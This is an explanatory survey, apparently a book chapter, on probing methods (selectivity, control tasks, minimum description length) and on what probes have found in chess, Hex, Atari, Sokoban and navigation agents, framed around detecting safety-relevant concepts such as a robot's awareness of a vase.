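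Shuffling the labels tests the probing procedure itself. When Hammersborg and Strümke gave their positions random labels, the corrected score was about 0 in every layer, as it should be. Because a single shuffle can score well by chance, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages over ten shuffles. *Refit the Probe* shuffles the labels of whole sequences, which preserves the order of labels within each one. Shuffling can't show whether a probe has the capacity to memorise, because no probe, however powerful, can predict a fresh random label for a state it has never seen.

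### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure that capacity. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training data, so a probe can label them correctly by memorising the part of speech assigned to each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task.

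To apply this to the robot, we need something that recurs. Suppose it works in 200 differently furnished rooms, all of which appear in both the training and the test episodes. The control task gives each room a random "yes" or "no", and the probe has to identify the room and recall its label. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Probe | "Vase ahead" | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
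| Linear | 88% | 61% | 88 − 61 = 27 points |
| Neural network | 93% | 89% | 93 − 89 = 4 points |

The neural-network probe is five points more accurate on vases, but it is also far better at memorising rooms, so the extra accuracy is weak evidence about the agent. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in real experiments on parts of speech. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. The neural-network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular method that disables random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

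*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that control robots, training probes of increasing width on both the real and the shuffled labels. If greater width improves accuracy much more on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, the activations probably contain information that only a stronger probe can extract.

Low selectivity doesn't show that a concept is missing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it means that researchers can't tell what the probe has exploited. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to such a control task is a lookup table, so the task may be too unlike the real one for a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialised network, so control accuracy depends on the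 representation as well as the probe. A probe for vases may thus have low selectivity even if the agent represents vases well, because the agent's activations also make rooms easy to recognise.

Recurring positions can also give a probe a shortcut. Suppose the robot always drives straight along the middle row and a vase stands in the centre on half the days. "Vase ahead" can then be true only in the second square. In a balanced dataset, a probe that outputs "yes" whenever the robot is in that square classifies every positive case and eight out of nine negative cases correctly, which gives it 94% accuracy without any information about the vase.

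*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses a control that would expose this shortcut. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the proportion of positive labels there but breaks the link between labels and individual states. The robot's probe would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, so its selectivity would be zero. Researchers could also prevent the problem by taking all negative examples from the second square.

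The Hex study also reports "selectivity", but its figures are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's because it uses a different control. The Hex researchers scramble the inputs and keep the true labels, whereas Hewitt and Liang replace the labels. They shuffle the board's cells, using the same rearrangement for every board, and run the network on the result. The scrambled board contains the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. The difference in accuracy therefore shows how much the probe benefits from the way the network processes properly arranged boards, rather than how much the probe could memorise. Part of the difference may arise only because the network never saw scrambled boards in training.

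### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts the labels, but not how hard they were to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines the two in one number. If two people both have the activations but only one has the labels, the *description length* is the number of bits she must send so that the other can reconstruct every label. Sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without help from the activations, and fewer if the activations make the labels predictable. The total must also include the bits needed to describe the probe, since otherwise an enormous probe that had memorised every label would appear to give a description length of zero.

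The *online code* includes this cost indirectly. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both people train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yₙ | zₙ)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The sum runs over all later labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct label yₙ, given the activations zₙ.

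In another example with invented numbers, the first 100 of 1,000 "vase ahead" labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for the next 300 and 0.95 for the last 600, these take 97 and 44 bits, for a total of 241. In another layer, the probe learns more slowly and gives the correct label probabilities of only 0.55 and 0.7 for the same two blocks, so the total is 667 bits. A probe trained on all 1,000 states might be equally accurate in both layers, but the concept is much easier to learn from the first. For an agent, each block should consist of whole episodes, for the same reason that the test set should.

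The *variational code* charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yₙ | zₙ)]

The distribution α describes the weights before training and β describes them afterwards, with some uncertainty about each. E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term measures how far training moved the weights from α. Weights that need high precision add more to this term, so training tends to remove units the probe doesn't need.

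Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment. In ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Measured by description length, the real labels were easier, taking 173,000 bits with the online code against 302,000 for the random ones. The variational code kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones. For this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

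The method also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In the second-lowest layer, a probe identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy in the trained network and 95.7% in one with random weights. The online code took 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one.

The two codes gave similar results in these experiments, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variational code often gave loose estimates and the online code gave much tighter ones. The online code is also easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training. A description length depends on the type of probe and the number of labels, so no fixed value separates a present concept from a missing one.

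### Agents with memory or search

A recurrent agent carries some activations from one time step to the next, and these act as its memory. Suppose the cleaning robot sees the vase and then turns towards the wall. The camera image no longer shows the vase, so a probe of the layers that process the image would fail. The robot might still have the vase's position in memory, so researchers need to probe the memory too. They need to record it while the agent plays whole episodes, because it would be empty if they showed the network only a single state.

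*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* applies its probes to the *cell state*, the part of the Sokoban agent's network that stores its memory. The concepts concern individual squares of the puzzle and depend on the agent's behaviour, so the correct labels change as it trains. The researchers therefore collected new episodes for every checkpoint, 1,000 for training the probes and 500 for testing. The chess study could reuse positions across checkpoints because whether a player has two bishops doesn't depend on how well AlphaZero plays.

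In other agents, some of the knowledge lies outside the network. AlphaZero combines its network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations before the agent chooses a move. The chess study probes only the network. In Hex, the agent began to pass tests of a concept by using search before probes found the concept in its network. A cleaning robot with an accurate simulator could also use search to discover that driving forward breaks the vase, even if its network did not represent vases.

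The division of work between search and evaluation also affects which concepts a network needs. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't have to predict how the exchange will end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to predict the rest. A probe for the outcome of an exchange could therefore succeed on AlphaZero's network and fail on Stockfish's evaluation function, even if both programs handled exchanges equally well.

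## Which concepts have probes found, and failed to find, in board-game agents?

Researchers have used probes to find many human concepts in board-game agents, including threats to the queen in chess and connecting patterns in Hex. The concepts that probes detected poorly or not at all are more relevant to the study of missing concepts. In AlphaZero's chess network, probes did badly on several facts about pawns. A small-board chess agent represented being in check only weakly, and a Hex agent's network encoded pointless moves less well than useful ones.

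Most of this evidence comes from three studies published in 2021 and 2022.

| | Chess, 8×8 board | Chess, 4×5 and 6×6 boards | Hex, 9×9 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* | Hammersborg and Strümke | *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* |
| Concepts | 93 from Stockfish 8, 116 others | 4 | 9 |
| Positions per concept | 50,363 to 100,000 for training, 30,000 for testing | 400,000 for training, 100,000 for testing | About 2,000 for training, 500 for testing |
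| Probe | Linear or logistic, with L1 penalty | Logistic, with L1 penalty | Linear |
| Baselines | Raw input, untrained network, random labels | Untrained network, random labels | Scrambled boards |
| Weakest results | Facts about pawns | Being in check (4×5 only) | Dead and captured cells |

### What AlphaZero's network represents

Stockfish 8 scores a chess position by adding up twelve components, such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, threats and king safety. It has separate values for each player and for different phases of the game, so the chess study could take 93 concepts from it. The researchers wrote another 116 narrower concepts themselves, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once, and how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

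AlphaZero trained for a million steps without seeing a Stockfish score or a human game. Probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score from the network's activations until about step 16,000, when their accuracy began to rise. It levelled off at step 128,000. From step 64,000, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 blocks, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations there accounted for over three quarters of the variation in the score.

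Many other concepts followed a similar course, with accuracy starting to climb at around 32,000 steps. A second training run from different random weights gave much the same results. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose through the first ten blocks and then stayed level. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* concludes that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside the paper's list of concepts. A follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searches for such features without human labels.

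Probe accuracy for threats rises gradually across AlphaZero's blocks because each convolution, the basic operation in a block, combines information only from neighbouring squares. The network needs several blocks to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the opposite one. In the earliest blocks, a probe for "can capture the queen" can succeed only when the attacker is close. A tester who probed only those blocks might wrongly conclude that the agent overlooks long-range attacks.

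The mate threat is the chess concept that most resembles a safety concept. It is present when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Probe accuracy for this concept rose throughout the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead and represents some consequences of the opponent's possible moves. Overlooking a mate threat usually loses the game, so a strong agent should represent this concept if reward shapes what it learns.

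### Where the chess probes did badly

Probes of AlphaZero predicted Stockfish's overall "threats" score relatively poorly. They predicted specific threats well, such as the capture of a queen, so the network evidently computes some of them. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero evaluates threats differently from Stockfish, or that it spreads the information over too many activations for a sparse probe to capture.

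For threats, material and imbalance, accuracy peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. Imbalance compares the two players' combinations of pieces, favouring two bishops over a bishop and a knight, for example. The network may use this information in early blocks and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

A second analysis makes the first explanation more likely for imbalance. The researchers predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from six Stockfish concepts:

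v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

Here v̂ is the predicted evaluation, c₁ to c₆ are the concept values, w₁ to w₆ are their weights and b is a constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weight for imbalance was never large and soon returned to about zero, and probes couldn't decode imbalance from the last block. We would expect both results if the network uses imbalance only as an intermediate step.

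The weight for king safety, by contrast, grew substantially from about 32,000 steps onwards. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, looked at games between saved versions of AlphaZero and judged that the version from step 64,000 differed from the one from step 32,000 mainly in its understanding of king safety. The later version won 79 of their 100 games and lost one. Kramnik gave his assessment before seeing the other results, so it is independent evidence. However, the formula relates concept values to the network's output without examining its activations, so it can't show that the network computes king safety as such.

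A few concepts scored close to zero in every block and at every training step. Low-scoring concepts disproportionately involved pawns. One was the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as that player's only bishop, which matters to chess players because such pawns get in the bishop's way.

The researchers suspect that the L1 penalty is partly responsible for the low score. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so the probe needs more nonzero weights to track them. The concept is also hard for any linear probe, because the probe must count only the pawns on the colour of square the bishop moves on. Even if the network represented the bishop's colour and every pawn's position perfectly, a weighted sum couldn't switch between counting pawns on light squares and counting pawns on dark ones. The low score is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores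 badly placed pawns.

A probe can also fail to find information that is present. Probes could predict the value of either player's pieces from every layer of AlphaZero, and even from the raw input, but they could predict the difference between the two values only after AlphaZero had trained. This is odd, because subtracting one probe's weights from the other's gives a probe for the difference.

The researchers attribute this to the sparsity of their probes, and an example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Suppose each player's material varies across positions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a sparse probe estimates it with a typical error of 1.5. Then r² is 1 − 1.5²/10² ≈ 0.98. Both players lose pieces as the game goes on, so the difference between them varies much less, say with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two errors are independent, subtracting the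 estimates gives

r² = 1 − (1.5² + 1.5²)/2² ≈ −0.13

which is worse than always guessing the average. The probe could reduce its errors by using more weights, but the penalty discourages this.

### When the probe disagrees with the label

The researchers also examined the 0.05% of test positions, about 15 in all, where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen partway through an exchange of queens. AlphaZero's network seems to account for the capture, whereas Stockfish relies on its search to do so. In these cases the probe's "error" reflects a real difference between the two programs. This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint that the researchers tried, so they had not picked it as a favourable example.

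*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* warns that no value of r² between 0 and 1 separates present concepts from absent ones. It recommends looking at how accuracy changes across layers and training steps, and treats a sharp jump to a high value as better evidence of a concept's presence than the value alone.

A high score can also come from a different property that usually accompanies the concept. Researchers usually address this by changing only the concept, but the rules of chess often prevent that. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attacking rook, moving the queen out of the rook's reach puts the king in check. Researchers can alter the network's activations instead, but this may produce combinations of activations that never occur in play and that later layers can't process sensibly.

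### Being in check on a small board

Hammersborg and Strümke trained one agent on a 4×5 board and another on a 6×6 board. They probed both for four concepts: having more material, threatening the opponent's queen, a mate threat and being in check. They describe the mate threat inconsistently, sometimes as the ability to checkmate and sometimes as the danger of being checkmated, so their results for it are hard to compare with AlphaZero's.

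The 4×5 agent trained for 100 rounds of 250 games each. Probes found a representation of material advantage first, of threats to the queen after about 30 rounds, and of mate threats after about 50. They could decode being in check only weakly throughout training. The 6×6 agent also represented check weakly at first, but its representation kept improving during training.

This result is surprising because a player in check must deal with it immediately. Hammersborg and Strümke say that the 4×5 agent nevertheless learned to play optimally. They searched the whole game tree and found that perfect play leads to a draw, and the agent drew almost all its games in simulation. These draws support the claim but don't prove it, because two weak players could also draw by making no progress.

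Their explanation is that a network that predicts which moves are legal should benefit from detecting check, because check rules out most moves. They argue that this matters less on the 4×5 board, where the ratio of legal to illegal moves is smaller, but they report no counts to support this.

It is unclear whether legal moves make up a smaller share of possible moves on the 4×5 board than on the 6×6 board. Queen and knight moves together cover every way a chess piece can travel. Counting them from every square of an empty board gives 288 possible moves on the 4×5 board and 740 on the 6×6 board. The share would be smaller on the 4×5 board only if an average position there had less than 39% as many legal moves as one on the 6×6 board. This is possible, but shrinking the board reduces the number of legal moves as well as the number of possible moves.

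Even if the ratio is smaller, the network may need the concept just as much. It could handle check without a single signal for it, for example by working out separately which squares are safe for the king. In programs modelled on AlphaZero, the search normally considers only legal moves, so it does little harm if the network gives some probability to illegal ones. This is true for both boards, so it can't explain the difference between the agents.

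The two agents also differed in ways unrelated to the rules:

| | 4×5 agent | 6×6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Activations per convolutional layer | 4 × 5 × 32 = 640 | 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 |
| Skip connections | No | Yes |

Any of these could explain the weaker result for check. Skip connections are a plausible explanation because they carry information forward even when the layers in between don't preserve it. A fairer test would be to train the same kind of network on boards of several sizes, measure the share of legal moves on each, and see whether probe accuracy varies with that share. Hammersborg and Strümke's software already allows boards of any size.

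For the 6×6 agent, probes could read only material advantage and the mate threat from the untrained network. Check and threats to the queen are therefore better evidence of what the agent learned.

### Pointless moves in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of six-sided cells. Each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges, and the game can't end in a draw. The main agent in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* has a network of eight layers with 512 units each. Playing first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional Hex program.

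Seven of the nine concepts are patterns that help a player connect pieces. In the simplest, the *bridge*, two empty cells lie between two pieces of the same colour, so if the opponent takes one, the player can take the other. The other two concepts are kinds of cell that a player shouldn't fill. A *dead cell* can't affect the result, whoever fills it. A *captured cell* effectively belongs to one player already, because if the opponent plays there, that player can reply with a move that makes the opponent's piece useless.

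The researchers made two versions of each concept's boards. In the short-term version, the pattern connects to the player's edges, so completing it wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern doesn't connect to the edges. The network encoded short-term patterns slightly better than long-term ones. Short-term patterns were easiest to decode from the final layers, and long-term patterns from the middle layers.

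Selectivity, the gain in accuracy over scrambled boards, was lower for dead and captured cells. It was also low for two patterns involving *ladders*, which are forced sequences of moves near an edge, but for a different reason. Probes detected the ladder patterns easily, perhaps because patterns along an edge can take fewer forms, so scrambling the board made less difference. A tester who looked only at selectivity could therefore conclude that an agent represents a concept poorly when the concept is actually easy to detect.

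All these concepts depend on which cells touch. The network doesn't receive this information directly, because its first layer treats the board as a list of cells. To see whether it learned the layout, the researchers compared the first-layer weights for different cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. The agent learned this layout at about the same time as the more complex concepts, rather than before them.

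The researchers then tested whether the agent acted on each concept, using 100 boards per concept. For the seven useful patterns, they arranged the board so that the agent would win if it completed the pattern and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven to win. For dead and captured cells, the agent passed the test if it left the cell empty for the rest of the game. It failed about a quarter of these tests.

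### Ignorance or indifference?

The Hex agent may fill these cells because its network doesn't recognise them, or because nothing in its training penalises a wasted move. Its training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, π(a) is the probability from the search and p(a) is the probability from the network. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. None of the terms depends on how many moves a win takes, so once the agent is sure to win, it isn't penalized for wasting a move.

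The agent's other games support this explanation. In one position, Black could win immediately, but most of 100 searches gave a higher probability to a slower winning move. In another, nearly every move had an estimated value above 0.98, and the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

The useful patterns provide better evidence. The agent passed the test less often when the researchers changed the boards so that it no longer had to complete the pattern at once. It had used the same patterns successfully when it had to, so an agent can fail a test just because it is indifferent to completing the pattern at once.

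However, indifference in play doesn't explain why probes read dead and captured cells less well. The researchers describe the agent as sometimes "either blind or agnostic" to a winning move, and here indifference may lead to blindness. If filling a dead cell rarely changes the result, training does little to make the network represent dead cells, just as it does little to make the cleaning robot represent a vase it can break without penalty. The artificial boards may also have contributed, because they combine patterns with randomly placed pieces and may look unlike anything in the agent's own games.

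A wasted move can lose a close game, so a more informative test would make the agent choose between a dead cell and the only winning move. If it reliably avoids the dead cell, its wasted moves elsewhere probably come from indifference. If it fills the cell and loses, it probably failed to recognise that the cell was dead. Testers should repeat this with the search switched off, since search alone might find the winning move. The study forced this kind of choice for the seven useful patterns, but not for dead and captured cells.

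### King safety in Stockfish

Newer versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network, whereas older versions used the hand-written function that supplied the concepts for the AlphaZero study. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the network for human concepts and compared how the network and the hand-written function treat features such as material, passed pawns and king safety. The comparison used *Shapley values*, which credit each feature with the average change it makes to the evaluation when the features are added in different orders.

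In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) found that the network and the hand-written function contained different knowledge. Pálsson also found that probe results were only moderately correlated with how important a concept was to an agent. Even an accurate probe for king safety would therefore not reliably show how much the network's evaluation depends on king safety.

King safety is also hard to define. Stockfish 8 computes it from the number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king, the pawns sheltering it and several other factors. As with threats, a low probe score may mean only that the network weighs these factors differently.

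*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) measures something different in a chess network, using the same Stockfish concepts. It determines which moves each layer favours and calculates how those moves would change a concept:

Δc = Σ p(a) [c(sₐ) − c(s)]

Here p(a) is the probability the layer gives to move a, s is the current position, and sₐ is the position after the move. For a concept such as the safety of the player's own king, a positive value means the layer tends to favour moves that make the king safer. This method doesn't train a probe for each concept, so a low value can't be due to a weak probe. But a layer may favour king-protecting moves for other reasons, so a high value doesn't show that the layer represents king safety.

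The forum post *the king token* examines the activations associated with the king in a transformer that predicts chess moves, and concludes that king safety is "in a way" represented there. This analysis is informal and exploratory, so it carries less weight than a controlled probing study.

### Go commentary and chess transformers

Few Go concepts have a ready-made formula like Stockfish's. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Tomlin, He and Klein took concepts from people's written comments on games and used them to study Go-playing agents. The Hex researchers regard this work and the AlphaZero study as early evidence that some of their own findings extend to other games.

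Comments let researchers study concepts that nobody has managed to program, but comments are incomplete labels. A commentator who doesn't mention a threat may have missed it or thought it too obvious. If researchers treat every position without a comment as a negative example, some of those labels will be wrong, and even a good probe will appear less accurate than it is.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a chess-playing transformer matched human concepts best in its early layers, with accuracy of up to 85%. Accuracy fell in deeper layers, which the study describes as a drift towards "alien representations". AlphaZero's results suggest a less dramatic possibility, that the network uses some concepts in its early layers and doesn't need them later. The study used neural-network probes as well as sparse ones, so the limits of linear probes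 are unlikely to fully explain the drop in accuracy.

The same study tested the transformer on Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a random order, making memorised openings useless. Concept recognition became significantly less accurate, and the study concludes that the learned representations are shallow. This may be right, but the drop could also come from the probe if it was fitted only to ordinary games. Unusual positions can change the network's activations enough to make such a probe inaccurate even when the network still represents the concept. If a new probe trained on Chess960 positions recovered the lost accuracy, that would show the network had represented the concept in those positions too.

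## What have probes found in Atari, navigation and control agents?

Probes have found information about collisions in the memory of a navigation agent and whole plans in the memory of a puzzle-solving agent. In Atari games, probes have often done badly on small objects such as balls and missiles. The ball in Pong, for example, decides the game but covers only a few pixels. All these agents are harder to probe than a chess network. A chess position describes the whole board, so a few lines of code can label it, whereas a screen image doesn't list the objects in it. A robot in a house may see only one room at a time, so whatever it has learned about the other rooms must be in its memory.

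### Labels from a console's memory

The Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, has only 128 bytes of working memory. A game must use it to store whatever it needs for the next frame, such as the position of the ball or the number of lives left. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated copies of the games' code to find which byte stores what. Their Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI) gives the true values of 308 variables across 22 games for every frame, so researchers don't have to label images by hand.

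AtariARI's variables are whatever the games' programmers needed to store, and few are themselves safety concepts. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, AtariARI gives the coordinates of the player and the ghosts, and a tester would have to compute "a ghost is about to catch the player" from those.

For each variable, Anand and colleagues trained a linear probe with 256 outputs, one for each value a byte can take. They used 35,000 frames for training and 10,000 for testing, removed duplicates, and dropped variables that hardly ever changed. They scored the probes with F1:

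F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a given value, precision is how often the probe is right when it predicts that value, and recall is the fraction of frames with that value that it identifies correctly. A perfect probe scores 1 on both.

Most of the networks in the study were encoders, not agents. Each turned a frame into 256 numbers and had learned from recorded frames without any reward. The table gives their average F1 on frames from games played with random actions.

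| Network | How it learned | Small objects | Player's position | Other objects | Score, clock, lives | Other variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always guesses the commonest value | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Untrained | Random weights | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| VAE | Compressing and redrawing frames | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Pixel prediction | Drawing the next frame | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
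| CPC | Picking out later frames from among others | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| ST-DIM | The same, but patch by patch | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Supervised | The labels themselves | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Every network did worst on small objects. Even the network trained on the labels reached only 0.66, so part of the difficulty comes from the task. The probe has to predict the exact byte, so an answer one pixel off counts as wrong.

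The training method also affects whether a network represents small objects. A frame has 160 × 210 = 33,600 pixels, so a ball of eight pixels makes up about 0.02% of it. If a network learns by reconstructing the frame, leaving out the ball adds almost nothing to its error. Anand and colleagues' method, ST-DIM, compares small patches of successive frames, which encourages the network to represent what is in each patch. When they removed the patch comparisons, F1 for small objects fell from 0.51 to 0.37. A household robot whose camera network learned by reconstructing images might likewise represent the sofa but omit a glass on the floor.

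A network can also learn an easy feature at the expense of others. The game Boxing shows a clock on screen, and a network can match successive frames almost perfectly using the clock alone. Probes of a network trained with CPC scored 0.79 on the clock but 0.15 and 0.04 on the opposing boxer's two coordinates. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar effect in image classifiers, which favoured the easier of two equally useful properties.

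### Probing Atari policies

Anand and colleagues also probed actual policies, one for each game, after 50 million steps of training with PPO. They compared each policy with an untrained network of the same design, using frames from the trained agent's own games. A selection of the results:

| Game | Agent's average score | F1, trained policy | F1, untrained network | F1, commonest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
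| Pong | 21 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 22 games | – | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

In 20 of the 22 games, the variables were harder to decode from the trained policy than from random weights. Asteroids was a tie, and the trained policy did better only in Tennis.

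Bad play doesn't explain why the trained policies average lower than the untrained networks. Five of the agents had an average game score of zero or below, and they may have learned little worth representing. Without them, the averages for the other 17 games are 0.26 for the trained policies and 0.35 for the untrained networks, a gap almost as wide as for all 22.

The Pong agent has a perfect score of 21, so it must use some information to position its paddle. That information may not be the ball's position, since researchers have found a Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle instead. But the network's design suggests a more ordinary explanation. Only two linear layers follow the encoder, one for the policy and one for the value, so the encoder's output needs to contain little more than whether to move up or down and an estimate of the coming reward. An earlier layer may well compute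 the ball's position, and the encoder's output may keep only whether the ball is above or below the paddle. In that case, a probe that classifies the ball's position as one of 256 values would fail even if the agent tracks the ball well.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that other policies and models need thorough study. A fairer test of the Pong agent would also probe its earlier layers and include relative concepts such as "the ball is above the paddle". The scores show that a policy can play very well even when probes recover facts about the game poorly from its last shared layer, but they don't show that the policy lacks those facts.

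### A plan in a Sokoban agent's memory

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* probes for concepts an agent would need in order to plan. In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable, an irreversible mistake like breaking a vase.

Their agent trained for 250 million steps and has no built-in model of the game. Its memory has the same layout as the board: each of its three layers stores 32 activations for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move. The researchers tested two concepts, both of which apply to single squares:

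- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to let each episode finish before labelling its states.

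The smallest probes read only the 32 activations for the square in question, so they have 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Larger ones read a three-by-three block of squares and have 1,440 weights. As a baseline, the researchers trained both kinds of probe on the raw observation.

The agent never visits many of the squares, so the researchers replaced accuracy with *macro F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five values. If "never" is correct for 80% of squares, a probe that always predicts "never" has an F1 of 0.89 for that value and 0 for the other four, so its macro F1 is 0.18.

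Probes of the agent's memory far outperformed the baselines for both concepts in all three layers. The three-by-three block helped the baseline a lot but the memory probes only a little. This suggests that the agent stores the plan for a square at that square, and that the probe isn't inferring it from the neighbours.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from one update to the next, both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plan better predicted what it later did.

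None of this proves that the agent acts on the plan, so the researchers changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally takes the short one. To make it represent value k at a square, they added the probe's weights for that value to the activations there:

g′ = g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. Each kind of level had 200 examples, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

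| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Both concepts are therefore decodable and used, at least in these hand-made levels. The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer, where random weights also succeeded in almost a third of cases. The random results also varied widely between sets of weights, with a standard deviation of over 30 points for the agent's route in every layer.

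The researchers also tracked the agent through its first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit reliably from extra computing time only once probes could read the two concepts well from its last layer. They also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different architecture and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

"Box push direction" is close to what a safety tester wants to know, because it predicts what the agent will do to an object. If a probe of the cleaning robot could predict "the robot will push the vase", it would warn the tester some moves ahead. But Sokoban's reward depends on the boxes, so the result doesn't tell us whether an agent also predicts its effects on things that its reward ignores.

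### Collisions and maps in a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find its way to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agent received only its position, its heading and the location of the goal. It had no camera or touch sensor, so it had to rely on memory. It still reached the goal in 95% of trips through houses it had never been in, though its routes were 63% as efficient as the shortest path.

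The agent's reward depends on progress towards the goal and on reaching it, with a deduction of 0.001 per step. There is no separate penalty for hitting a wall. Wijmans and colleagues nevertheless found that a linear probe could read from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on new houses. With only ten of the 3,072 activations, the probe was still 96% accurate.

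This is the clearest case so far of a probe finding a named safety concept in a trained agent, and it fits the argument that reward shapes what a network represents. A blind agent can locate a wall only by bumping into it, and an agent that didn't notice the bump would keep pushing. Collisions therefore affect its reward even though the reward function has no term for them.

Wijmans and colleagues compare the probe's 98% accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing, but if most moves didn't end in a collision, a probe that always predicted "no collision" would also beat 50%. The success with ten activations makes that explanation less likely, because those ten also separated collisions, free forward moves and turns into distinct clusters. A more important limitation for safety is that the probe detects collisions that have already happened. An agent can represent those without representing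 a collision it is about to cause.

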